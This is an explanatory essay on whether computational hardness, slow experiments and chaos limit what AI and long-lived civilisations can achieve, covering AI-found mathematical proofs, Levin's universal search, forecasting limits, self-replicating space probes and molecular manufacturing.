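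Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a job-scheduling method that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It sped up one of the calculations used to train the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. A later system of the same type, Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, set a new record for packing circles into a square after testing only 150 programs.

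In October 2026 an OpenAI model made a much bigger improvement in multiplying large matrices. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for matrices with n rows, and decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. The new method brings the exponent as close to 2.25 as desired. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, that means about a billion steps instead of the textbook method's trillion. In practice, the constant factors may well cancel much of this gain.

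### Limits that AI has proved

In November OpenAI followed its faster method for multiplying matrices with a proof that no faster one is possible. According to Kasanmascheff, no exact algorithm that uses only additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can have an exponent below 2.25. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has announced a conflicting proof that the exponent is 2. OpenAI's result has stronger support, because the proof checker Lean has confirmed its main case.

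The limit most relevant to hard problems is VP ≠ VNP, which models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved separately on 23 November. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have one product for each way of choosing an entry from every row without using a column twice. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that a 13-by-13 table has more than six billion of these products.

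The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a computer can turn entries into zeros until the determinant is a single product. For a 100-by-100 table this takes about 330,000 multiplications. Nothing similar works for the permanent, and the best known general method needs about 10³² steps, or some 4,000 years on the assumed cluster. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size, and the new proofs confirm this.

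In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson says he was excited in August by a proof that computing the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers takes at least about n² log log n steps, barely more than the n² steps needed to read the table. Only three months later, the lower bound exceeded every polynomial in n.

VP ≠ VNP does not depend on any unproved assumption, and it applies even to a superintelligence. But it covers only exact calculation with arithmetic operations. Programs that manipulate individual bits are not limited to those operations, which is one reason the result does not settle P versus NP.

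Engineers can also often solve an easier problem instead. If each row of the table stands for a worker, each column for a job, and a 1 for a worker who can do that job, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. A manager needs only one such assignment, which a computer can find quickly. A computer can also estimate the count quickly, using a randomised method that Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found in 2001 for tables without negative numbers.

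Another proof found by AI limits the speed-ups to expect from quantum computers. In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that an exponential quantum speed-up requires a problem with special structure, when speed is measured by how often the computer consults its input. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof on 6 November, which its system found on the third day of computing and which has been formalised in Lean. The new theorem covers a much wider range of tasks than the earlier one on unstructured search, which covered finding one marked item. Neither theorem proves Aaronson's NP Hardness Assumption, because NP-complete problems have structure.

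### Levin's universal search

A civilisation with enough time might be able to skip the research and try every algorithm instead. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that does this for any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives each k-bit program about 2^(−k) of the total time. It checks each candidate solution the programs produce and stops at the first correct one.

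Suppose a k-bit program solves the problem in T steps, including the check. Levin's procedure gives that program one step in every 2^k, so it finds the solution after about 2^k × T steps. The factor 2^k does not depend on the problem's size. If P equals NP, this half-century-old procedure therefore already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever they exist, which makes it fast in the theoretical sense, but nobody knows whether P equals NP.

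The constant factor makes the procedure almost useless. If the best program takes a million steps, the assumed cluster could find it within a year only if it were at most 74 bits long, or about nine characters of ordinary text. The computer around the star could reach 190 bits in a billion years, and Lloyd's universe 378 bits, or 47 characters. For a program of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, the factor is about 10²⁴⁰⁸. A more compact programming language would help, but useful algorithms rarely fit in one line of text.

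### What intelligence adds to blind search

A researcher considers some programs more likely than others. If they assign the right program a probability q, finding it takes about 1/q attempts instead of 2^k. A language model trained on a lot of code might reduce the uncertainty from eight bits per character to one. Finding the 1,000-character program would then take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, which is far fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ but still impossibly many.

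Recognising partial progress helps far more, as it did with the lock that had a light for each group of digits. If the program consists of 50 ideas with 20 bits of uncertainty each, and the researcher can confirm them one at a time, the search takes at most about 52 million attempts. Mathematicians do something like this when they prove a lemma, and Lean lets an AI system confirm each step without waiting for a human expert. Starting from an existing method also shortens the search, as it did when researchers had to find the right modification to Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm.

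The cost of recent discoveries suggests that AI systems gain a great deal in these ways. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical problems whose main result had not advanced in at least a decade (Willison, 2026). If a chip that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second costs $2 an hour, $2,000 buys about 4 × 10²¹ steps. With that many steps, Levin's procedure could find a million-step program of at most 51 bits, or six characters. The proofs were far longer than that, so the models cannot have found them by anything like blind search.

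AlphaFold, a learned method, had already bypassed a search that looked hopeless, but it could learn from more than 100,000 measured structures. An unknown algorithm for an NP-complete problem may have no such examples to learn from, and its parts may do nothing useful until they are all in place. Finding it would then be like guessing the 500-bit key to the vault, and intelligence would hardly help. Nobody knows whether important algorithms of this kind exist. We can infer little about how common they are from the successes of 2026 because, as Willison points out, OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

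## Could experiment and unpredictability be the tighter limit?

Many of AI's biggest successes in 2026 were in mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Most technologies need slower tests. Doctors have to give a new drug to patients and wait, and engineers have to keep a new alloy under load until it cracks. Some writers therefore expect slow experiments, missing data and chaotic systems to limit research more than any shortage of thinking.

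### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Hiring more pilots does not help an air force that has run out of planes. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), uses this comparison to ask what would limit progress if intelligence became plentiful. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists five factors:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, however clever the experimenter.
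- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and the risk of harming people restrict what researchers can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects all of these limits except physical laws to loosen with time. Researchers could replace some animal experiments with tests on cells, build a larger accelerator or redesign clinical trials. He thinks AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent, because the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and because some could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to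 edit genes.

This is good evidence that a lack of ideas has delayed some discoveries. It is weaker evidence about fields where progress depends on long trials, because the examples include only discoveries that existing experiments could support. In a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks he describes are unavoidable, since AI may apply more intellectual labour to them than civilisation has devoted to any subject.

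### Experiments that must wait for one another

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that experimental work "cannot be accelerated arbitrarily". Making a candidate drug takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, clinical trials take years, and some long-term effects take decades to appear. Predicting a result does not remove the wait for evidence, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012.

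Luuk tests the argument with a simulated researcher who chooses one hypothesis at a time and spends a fixed time testing it. Some hypotheses become testable only after the researcher has confirmed others. A fraction r of the available hypotheses would bring progress. The researcher's intelligence, β, is the probability of picking the best one, and otherwise the choice is random. Each test therefore succeeds with probability

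β + (1 − β)r.

When good hypotheses are very rare, a superintelligence with β = 0.9 succeeds nine times as often as an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1. In the simulation with slow physical tests, the superintelligence finished 8.9 times as fast. Even a perfect chooser needed about nine tests, so it took 902 units of time when each test took 100 units and 9.4 when each took one.

The ninefold ceiling depends on the doubtful assumption that the ordinary researcher picks the best hypothesis one time in ten, no matter how many bad ones there are. If β were zero for the ordinary researcher and one hypothesis in a million were good, the superintelligence would be about 900,000 times as fast. The minimum of nine tests is more convincing because it comes from tests that have to wait for earlier results.

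The model leaves out parallel trials, although Luuk discusses them. Suppose a machine depends on 50 ideas, each one of about a million possibilities, and researchers can look for each idea only after finding the one before it. If a test takes a year, a single laboratory could need 52 million years. A million laboratories could test every possibility for one idea at the same time and find all 50 in 50 years. Adding more laboratories would not shorten this. Amodei thinks many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time.

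### When the data fit more than one explanation

Majumdar (2026), in *The Existential Theory of Research*, treats discovery as a mathematical problem with three barriers: representation, observation and computation. A scientist wants to recover an unknown list of d numbers, such as a sound recording, from m measurements, each a weighted sum of those numbers. An explanation builds the list from a catalogue of N patterns, and it is simple, or sparse, if it uses only a small number, k, of them.

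The representation barrier is that something simple in one scientific language can be complicated in another. If a phenomenon needs K₁ patterns in one language and K₂ in another, then

K₁ × K₂ ≥ 1/μ²,

where μ is the largest overlap between a pattern from one language and a pattern from the other. (Each language must be a set of d patterns at right angles to one another.) For a recording of a million samples, described either by moments in time or by pure tones, μ is 1/1,000 and the product is at least a million. A click lasting a single sample therefore needs all million tones.

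The observation barrier is a minimum number of measurements. For the usual random ways of measuring, recovering every explanation with k patterns from a catalogue of N takes about k log(N/k) measurements, times a constant. With ten patterns from a catalogue of a million, that is about 115 times the constant. The computation barrier is that finding the explanation with the fewest patterns is NP-hard. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten patterns from a million.

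Majumdar's main theorem is that no research method can guarantee all three of simple explanations in incompatible languages, recovery of every sparse explanation from too few measurements, and exact answers in polynomial time for every input. Each guarantee is impossible by itself, so giving up two does not secure the third, although Majumdar presents the result as a three-way trade-off. Ruling out the last guarantee also requires that P and NP differ, which the theorem does not state. The results concern sparse explanations, weighted-sum measurements and the worst case. Majumdar also describes conditions under which fast methods reliably find the right explanation.

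A second theorem concerns a measure of difficulty,

U = K × (1/γ) × log(1 + C),

where K is the number of patterns in the explanation, C is the number of computing steps, and γ measures how well the data separate one simple explanation from another. The theorem says that U is at least K log 2/γ. This follows immediately from the definition, because any computation takes at least one step.

If γ is zero, two different simple explanations produce the same data and no amount of computing can show which is right, so the researcher needs a new kind of measurement. Choosing the wrong language can also increase the number of measurements needed, because a phenomenon that takes ten patterns to describe in the right language will usually take all d in another. Majumdar's formula for the extra measurements fails when all d are needed, where its logarithm is zero, but ordinary algebra shows that finding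 d unknown numbers takes d measurements.

### Why forecasts run out

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Extending the forecast by ten days then requires measurements 32 times as precise. Extending it by 40 days requires a million times the precision, and extending it by a year requires about 10⁵⁵ times. Heninger and Johnson wrote in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that weather simulations became useless after about ten days.

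In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres apart. If the ball is slightly off course, it leaves a disc at the wrong angle and drifts further off on its way to the next. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and the ball may miss the next disc.

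A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Improving the precision a million-fold, to the width of an atom, adds only about nine more. The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics prevents much further improvement, because fixing the position more exactly makes the speed less certain. Even without that principle, a player who knew the position to within the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, could predict only 47 bounces.

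Long timescales make forecasting harder. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in the predicted orbits of the inner planets grow by a factor of about 2.7 every five million years. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁷ over a billion years.

Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable even when its exact course is not. Climate records, for instance, show how warm a typical July will be. But in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

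### Control instead of prediction

Heninger concludes that chaos limits how well even a superintelligence could play pinball, but acknowledges that expert players avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically by catching it on a flipper and aiming for a familiar ramp. In a LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, critics reply that a limit on forecasting does not imply a limit on skill. One quotes a report that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

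Frequent corrections can replace long forecasts. Suppose a machine measures the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudges it back on course. The error grows about fivefold, to half a millimetre, before the next correction, so the machine can keep the ball on its path indefinitely. In principle it needs only about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) of new information per bounce. A forecaster needs the same amount for each bounce but has to get it all from the first measurement.

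The LessWrong critics give the example of the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor, which would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems did not keep adjusting the magnetic fields. They add that speed, accurate prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. A motor can even keep a pendulum balanced upside down without measuring anything, by shaking its pivot fast enough.

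*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that if planning were impossible in a world full of chaotic systems, people could not plan either. It adds that anyone who claims chaos would stop a superintelligence has to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world. These replies are convincing for engineering, because engineers choose what to build and can include sensors and controls. They are less convincing for a system that nobody can reach, or push hard enough to control it, such as a distant star.

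### Computational irreducibility

A system can also be hard to predict when we know its rules and starting state exactly. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through its steps. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he argues that no AI can shortcut such a process. He relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's. By this principle, the computations of a brain or an AI are no more sophisticated than those of the process it is trying to predict.

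Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly change colour according to their neighbours' colours. The network had to continue the pattern without applying the rule. It continued simple patterns correctly but got the details of complicated ones wrong. The network had only about 800,000 adjustable numbers, so the experiment is weak evidence about much larger systems. Wolfram says future engineering might improve the results.

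The principle is a hypothesis, but in 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved something similar for one automaton, Rule 110. They showed that predicting it is among the hardest problems in P to speed up by dividing the work among many processors. But following a row of a billion cells for a billion steps takes 10¹⁸ cell updates, which today's computers can manage. Irreducibility rules out a shortcut but does not make the work grow exponentially, and a faster computer can still finish before the real process does.

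Wolfram accepts that science and technology have concentrated on "pockets" of reducibility, where shortcuts exist. His *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) suggests that larger minds could use more of these pockets. Engineers can also deliberately stay inside them. His *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) examines Turing machines, a minimal model of a computer, that seem to add one to any number. One machine is correct for every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. But thousands of smaller machines always add one correctly, most of them in a fairly simple way, and an engineer can choose one of those.

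Wolfram replies that people would have no reason to run a program if they could foresee everything it would do. But engineers do not need to foresee everything. They can prove that a machine will always add correctly without knowing the answer to any particular sum, and they can show that a bridge will stand without predicting how each molecule will move.

### How a billion years changes the ranking

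A thousand-year experiment is useless to anyone who wants a result this century, but a civilisation that lasts a billion years could run a million of them in a row. The table compares slow experiments with limits that extra time hardly changes. The last row assumes a computer that uses the Sun's entire output and tests one design with each operation.

| Task | In a century | In a billion years |
|---|---|---|
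| Ten-year experiments, one after another | 10 | 100 million |
| Thousand-year experiments, one after another | 0 | 1 million |
| Pinball bounces forecast from one atom-scale measurement | 12 | 12 |
| Yes-or-no choices settled by trying every combination | 188 | 211 |

For the next hundred years, experiments are probably the tighter limit in fields such as medicine. Even if AI produced a century of progress in a decade, a fifty-year study of ageing would still be unfinished at the end of that decade. Over a billion years, waiting for experiments matters much less. With enough laboratories, 50 ideas that each needed a thousand-year test could be tested in 50,000 years, even if each test depended on the last. By contrast, having ten million times as long would let the exponential search cover only 23 more choices.

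Some missing data, like the key to the lost archive, can never be recovered. But engineers seldom need to know about one particular past event, because they can usually recreate the conditions they want to study.

### Building and testing as a search

Researchers can also search by making things and seeing which work. One laboratory has tested trillions of random proteins at once, and evolution has involved far more trials. Physical trials and computation both use energy, so we can compare how many designs a civilisation could test with each.

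A cell uses roughly 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules to join 100 amino acids into a protein. That is the minimum energy needed to erase about 15,000 bits at room temperature. If simulating the protein erases more bits than that, making it uses less energy than simulating it, even on a perfectly efficient conventional computer. A detailed simulation erases far more, because following tens of thousands of atoms through a millisecond of folding takes around 10¹⁹ calculations.

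Large machines are different because producing the materials for a one-tonne machine might take 10¹¹ joules, enough in principle to erase more than 10³¹ bits. Engineers therefore save energy by simulating most designs and building only the best. The table is for a civilisation that spends the Sun's whole output for a billion years on one kind of test, with an assumed 10²⁰ bit operations per simulation.

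| Kind of test | Designs tested | Yes-or-no choices covered |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a design | 3 × 10⁴³ | 144 |
| Making a small protein | 3 × 10⁵⁹ | 198 |
| Building a one-tonne machine | 10³² | 107 |

These are rough upper limits, since they leave out the energy for equipment and measurement. Matter is not the main constraint on the protein tests. If each test took a second and the civilisation reused the atoms, the proteins in use at any moment would weigh about 0.003% as much as the Earth.

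Physical tests have the greatest advantage when simulation takes exponential time. If the work doubles with each additional electron, an exact calculation for 100 strongly interacting electrons takes about 10³⁰ steps, while a laboratory can make a sample and measure it. Simulation is better for processes that are slow or dangerous, such as a century of corrosion in a reactor.

Neither kind of test makes an exponential search manageable. Going by the estimates for natural protein families, even 3 × 10⁵⁹ random proteins would almost certainly include none with the rarest functions.

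## Do the technologies expected of long-lived civilisations depend on hard problems?

Writers who expect a civilisation to last for millions of years often expect it to have self-replicating space probes and machines that build objects atom by atom. Nobody has built either. Computational hardness would block them only if the cases engineers face are hard and too large for any computer to solve, anything short of the optimal solution would fail, and no other design would provide the same capability.

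### A probe that builds copies of itself

A self-replicating probe would land in another planetary system, copy itself using local material and launch the copies onwards. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send such probes to every galaxy still reachable despite the expansion of the universe.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task a person can do. They rely on these assumptions in place of a blueprint. They choose a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Some natural replicators are lighter, since the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and an acorn grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would have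 run on nuclear fusion and taken 500 years to copy itself.

Launchers near the Sun would supply the speed, so the probe would carry fuel only for slowing down. The amount of fuel needed grows exponentially with speed. With nuclear fission, stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light requires a 31-tonne probe. Stopping it from 80% of the speed of light requires 32 million tonnes, and stopping it from 99% requires more than the mass of Jupiter. This growth comes from physics, and engineers can avoid it by choosing a lower speed or a better fuel.

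The table lists the three designs that carry rockets. The last two columns show how long launching would take if a cloud of collectors around the Sun put all its power into the launch.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Probe mass | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
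| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These times include spare probes. At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade, so the plan includes 40 probes for each galaxy. At the lower speeds, two are enough.

The collectors would be made from Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use a tenth of the power to throw material into orbit, where other machines would turn half of it into more collectors. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, each square kilometre would supply material for about 670 more within five years. Six of these five-year rounds would be enough to surround the Sun, and they calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years. The exact figures matter little, because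 even if each round multiplied the collectors only tenfold, 17 rounds would be enough, and they would take 85 years.

The replicator is the only part of this plan that might require an enormous search, and Armstrong and Sandberg do not design one. They acknowledge that showing a machine to be compatible with known physics is much easier than estimating when, how or whether anyone could build it.

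### Looking for a case against settlement

In a 2014 review for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, Nick Beckstead looked for arguments that people could never settle other stars. He found several books and papers by people who thought it possible, and none arguing that it was impossible in principle. He thought the fact that only enthusiasts might be writing books on the subject could only partly explain this, because the sceptical articles he found were so weak. Some were based on the claim that weightlessness would make long voyages too unhealthy, which ignores the option of spinning the ship to simulate gravity. Another included the claim that hitting a grain of salt would be like meeting a hydrogen bomb, but at a tenth of the speed of light, a one-milligram grain would release only about as much energy as 100 kilograms of TNT.

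The best objection came from the novelist Charles Stross, the only pessimist among the four people Beckstead interviewed. Stross estimated that modern industry needs at least a billion people, counting those who teach, feed and entertain the workers, and could not see how a colony of fewer than hundreds of thousands of people could replace that industry. But even Stross thought settlement would be likely if people developed advanced AI and robots.

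Two of the others, Sandberg and the engineer Robert Zubrin, thought that only new physics could make settlement impossible. This overlooks the possibility that physics allows the necessary designs but nobody can find them. Still, the obstacles Beckstead lists include energy, radiation, inbreeding, cost and political resistance, none of which is a search problem.

### Furnaces, spare parts and ageing

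In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), Peter Marinko, who has spent a career in metallurgy and industrial engineering, accepts that physics allows such probes. He doubts the step in which the probe mines local material and builds a copy of itself, which most plans cover in one sentence.

The first difficulty is separating useful elements from asteroid dust. Factories on Earth do this with gravity, water and air, which an asteroid lacks or has in the wrong form. The next difficulty is smelting, because a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining and making that lining requires a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that works through this circular dependency process by process.

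A probe also cannot make some of its own parts. A NASA study in 1980 assumed that a replicating factory could produce 90–96% of its own components and would import the rest, which engineers call "vitamins". Marinko points out that these are the most difficult parts to make, such as computer chips, precision bearings and sensors. Even wire insulation is a problem, because on Earth it is made from oil, which comes from living things.

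Relying on imported parts would also end exponential growth. A 500-tonne replicator that makes 96% of itself needs 20 tonnes of imported parts for each copy. If it arrives with 200 tonnes of them, it and its descendants can make ten copies in total. Raising the share to 99.6% allows a hundred, but only a replicator that makes all its own parts can keep copying itself indefinitely.

Readers of the article offered partial answers. Some asteroids are largely metallic iron and nickel, others contain a few percent of organic compounds, and a probe can create artificial gravity by spinning. Glass could insulate wires at low voltages. Several readers pointed out that living things already replicate without imported parts, and suggested a partly biological probe. The readers identified options to investigate, but nobody produced the detailed process plan that Marinko asked for.

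### Designing a factory that makes all its own parts

Part of Marinko's problem is computational. Suppose engineers have a catalogue of 10,000 industrial processes, each listed with its inputs and outputs. A program can easily check whether a factory could copy itself. It starts with a list of the factory's tools and the raw materials, adds everything they can make, and repeats this with the longer list until nothing new appears, which takes at most 10,000 rounds. It then checks that, for each of the factory's parts, there is an available process that makes it.

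Finding the lightest factory that passes this test is NP-hard. Even if every tool came ready-made, choosing the lightest set that can do every job would be the set cover problem, which is also NP-hard. But a simple heuristic works fairly well for set cover. It repeatedly adds the tool that covers the most remaining jobs per kilogram, and for 10,000 jobs the resulting set is never more than about ten times as heavy as the lightest one.

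A real factory would be harder to plan because its tools depend on one another, so a heuristic might do worse. But a very wasteful plan would still work. Armstrong and Sandberg's heavier replicator has nearly 17 million times the mass of the lighter one, and launching it to every reachable galaxy would still take no more than 11,400 years. The plan doesn't need to be optimal, so the third condition for a real barrier isn't met.

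The catalogue is a bigger obstacle. Nobody has written one for asteroid material, and compiling it would require running furnaces, testing linings and observing how dust behaves in near-weightlessness. A long-lived civilisation has time for such trials. It could also use slower computers or living cells if it never learned to make modern chips in a small factory.

Ageing is partly a limit of physics. Radiation damages materials, atoms slowly drift out of place, and repair systems wear out too. Marinko notes that engineers have almost no experience of machines working for longer than about 50 years. Suppose that half of all probes survive each 10,000 years of flight. After 100,000 years, about one in 1,000 still works, so launching 5,000 gives a 99% chance that at least one arrives. After a million years, only one in 10³⁰ would still work, so launching spare probes would no longer help.

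Within a galaxy, short trips avoid this problem. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe covers ten light years in a century and can then build fresh copies. Flights between galaxies take millions or billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that materials that stay inert on the way to another star could also last until another galaxy, but this is much less certain.

| Difficulty | Kind of barrier | Possible way round it |
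|---|---|---|
| Fuel for slowing down | Physics | Fly more slowly or use a better fuel |
| Dust between galaxies | Physics | Send spare probes or add shields |
| Ageing in flight | Physics and testing | Make short trips and repair the probe |
| Separating ores and lining furnaces | Testing and building | Run trials on asteroid material |
| Making every part | Search, testing and building | Accept a heavier factory |
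| Taking Mercury apart | Building | Use each round of collectors to make more |

### Planning a route through the galaxy

Finding the shortest route for one ship to visit every star in the Milky Way would be a round-trip problem with at least 100 billion stops. Using self-replicating probes does not require solving it, because each settlement can launch several probes in different directions.

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, gives a simple algorithm for planning this expansion. Each settlement, including each new one, can launch a limited number of probes. At every step, the algorithm picks the unsettled star with the shortest total path from home through existing settlements, and sends a probe there from the last settlement on that path.

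The fastest plan for settling a galaxy may be hard to find exactly. In the similar freeze-tag problem, one robot must wake many others, each of which can then help wake the rest. Finding the quickest schedule is NP-hard. But when Vallstrom tested an algorithm on a simulated galaxy, the path to the last star settled was less than 1% longer than a straight line. Since no path is shorter than a straight line, even a perfect plan could finish only about 1% sooner.

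The probes would reach every star in the Milky Way in about 500,000 years if they started near its centre, travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and took no time to build new probes. If they stopped every ten light years and spent 500 years making copies, as in Freitas's design, they would take about three million years.

Vallstrom also points out that no civilisation can keep expanding exponentially. If the number of settlements doubled at regular intervals, the 37th doubling would use up 100 billion stars. In open space, the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time, so a civilisation cannot overcome an exponential search by spreading through space. Vallstrom adds that endless doubling would make P equal NP, because each settlement could divide a logic puzzle in two and pass the halves on to new settlements. Strictly, P is defined for a single computer, so such an expansion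 would instead contradict Aaronson's NP Hardness Assumption.

### Building with single atoms

Molecular manufacturing would use tiny machines to put atoms or small groups of atoms exactly where a design specifies. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence could probably develop this technology. They add that the book's warning about AI does not depend on this claim.

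They note that living cells already contain molecular motors and factories, but argue that evolution has probably missed better designs because it rarely finds changes that are useful only together. If five genes must work together and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five. An arm for placing atoms would be useless until it was complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one even if engineers could easily build it.

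Weak forces hold folded proteins in shape, whereas diamond has strong bonds in every direction. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler calculated how machines made from stiff materials like diamond would perform, including a gear of about 3,500 atoms. In 1998 Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might fail, but argue that engineers need only one design that works.

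This is a good argument that physics leaves room for better machines than cells, and that there are many alternatives to try. It is much less informative about how long the work would take. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that the task is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing would not take very long.

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Their first goal was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface with a molecular tool.

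This is difficult because, at such a small scale, a tool can hold the carbon only by bonding to it, and must then break that bond without pulling the carbon off the surface again. In simulations, a tip containing germanium atoms failed to place the carbon four times out of five, and one containing silicon always failed. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Tools could also stick to one another or pick up stray hydrogen atoms.

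The physicist Philip Moriarty tried to test the idea in a laboratory but gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant surface, so an experimenter could not tell whether a placement had worked. In 2023 titotal guessed that molecular manufacturing was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all.

Researchers have since completed part of this first step. Jobes, Ma and colleagues (2026), including Merkle, worked at the company CBN Nano Technologies and moved pairs of carbon atoms from molecules to chosen sites on a silicon surface covered with hydrogen. They placed the pairs in patterns and joined several into chains. The experiment shows the value of switching materials, but it does not show that the original plan for diamond works, and it is still a very long way from a machine that copies itself.

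### Why seeing each atom matters

Moriarty's trouble with images matters because whether molecular manufacturing is an exponential search depends on whether the machine can detect its errors. Suppose a machine builds Drexler's gear two atoms at a time, which takes 1,750 placements, and each placement succeeds 99% of the time. If the machine can't detect errors, only about one gear in 43 million will be free of them. Checking each placement and redoing the failures would bring the total to about 1,768 attempts for one correct gear.

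Even the poor success rate in the first germanium simulations would then be tolerable. If one placement in five works, a builder who can check and repair needs about 8,750 attempts to make the gear. Without checks, the chance of a perfect gear is about one in 10¹²²³. The 500-bit lock and the lock with a light for each group of digits differ in the same way. The figure of 8,750 holds only if a failed attempt does no lasting damage, which is not always true in chemistry.

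Simulation could be a second computational obstacle. Calculating exactly how electrons behave is intractable in general, and titotal notes that good approximate calculations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers. He therefore doubts that theory will make experiments unnecessary. But designers can again choose structures that are easier to calculate, or build a sample and measure it.

Molecular manufacturing therefore fails the fourth condition for a real barrier unless every suitable material has the same problems. Far more materials exist than anyone has tested, which gives titotal some hope for materials other than diamond. The evidence so far suggests that the work would require a long series of experiments, each depending on the last. The series could easily be too long for a plan that allows only a few years, but a civilisation with a million years could complete it.

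### How much work would each technology take?

Much of this disagreement persists because hardly anyone has estimated how difficult particular technologies are. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes this criticism of forecasts in which AI develops molecular manufacturing or nearly light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Such forecasts depend on how capable AI becomes, which researchers have studied in detail, and on how much work the technology takes, which they have mostly neglected.

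Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes a three-step method. A researcher would first define one technology exactly, such as a probe that copies itself and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light. The researcher would then state the number, speed and capability of the AI workers, and what machines they control. Finally, the researcher would estimate how long these workers would need, or what resources they would use. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robots and found that it could double in size within weeks.

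To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose Marinko's catalogue has 10,000 processes, each needing 100 years of one expert's thinking and five years of trials. A billion AI workers with the ability and speed of human experts could do the thinking in about nine hours, if they could divide it perfectly. If the longest chain of processes in which each depends on the one before has ten links, the trials take 50 years. Adding another billion workers would save less than five hours. An estimate like this would show which assumption people should argue about, in this case the length of the chain.

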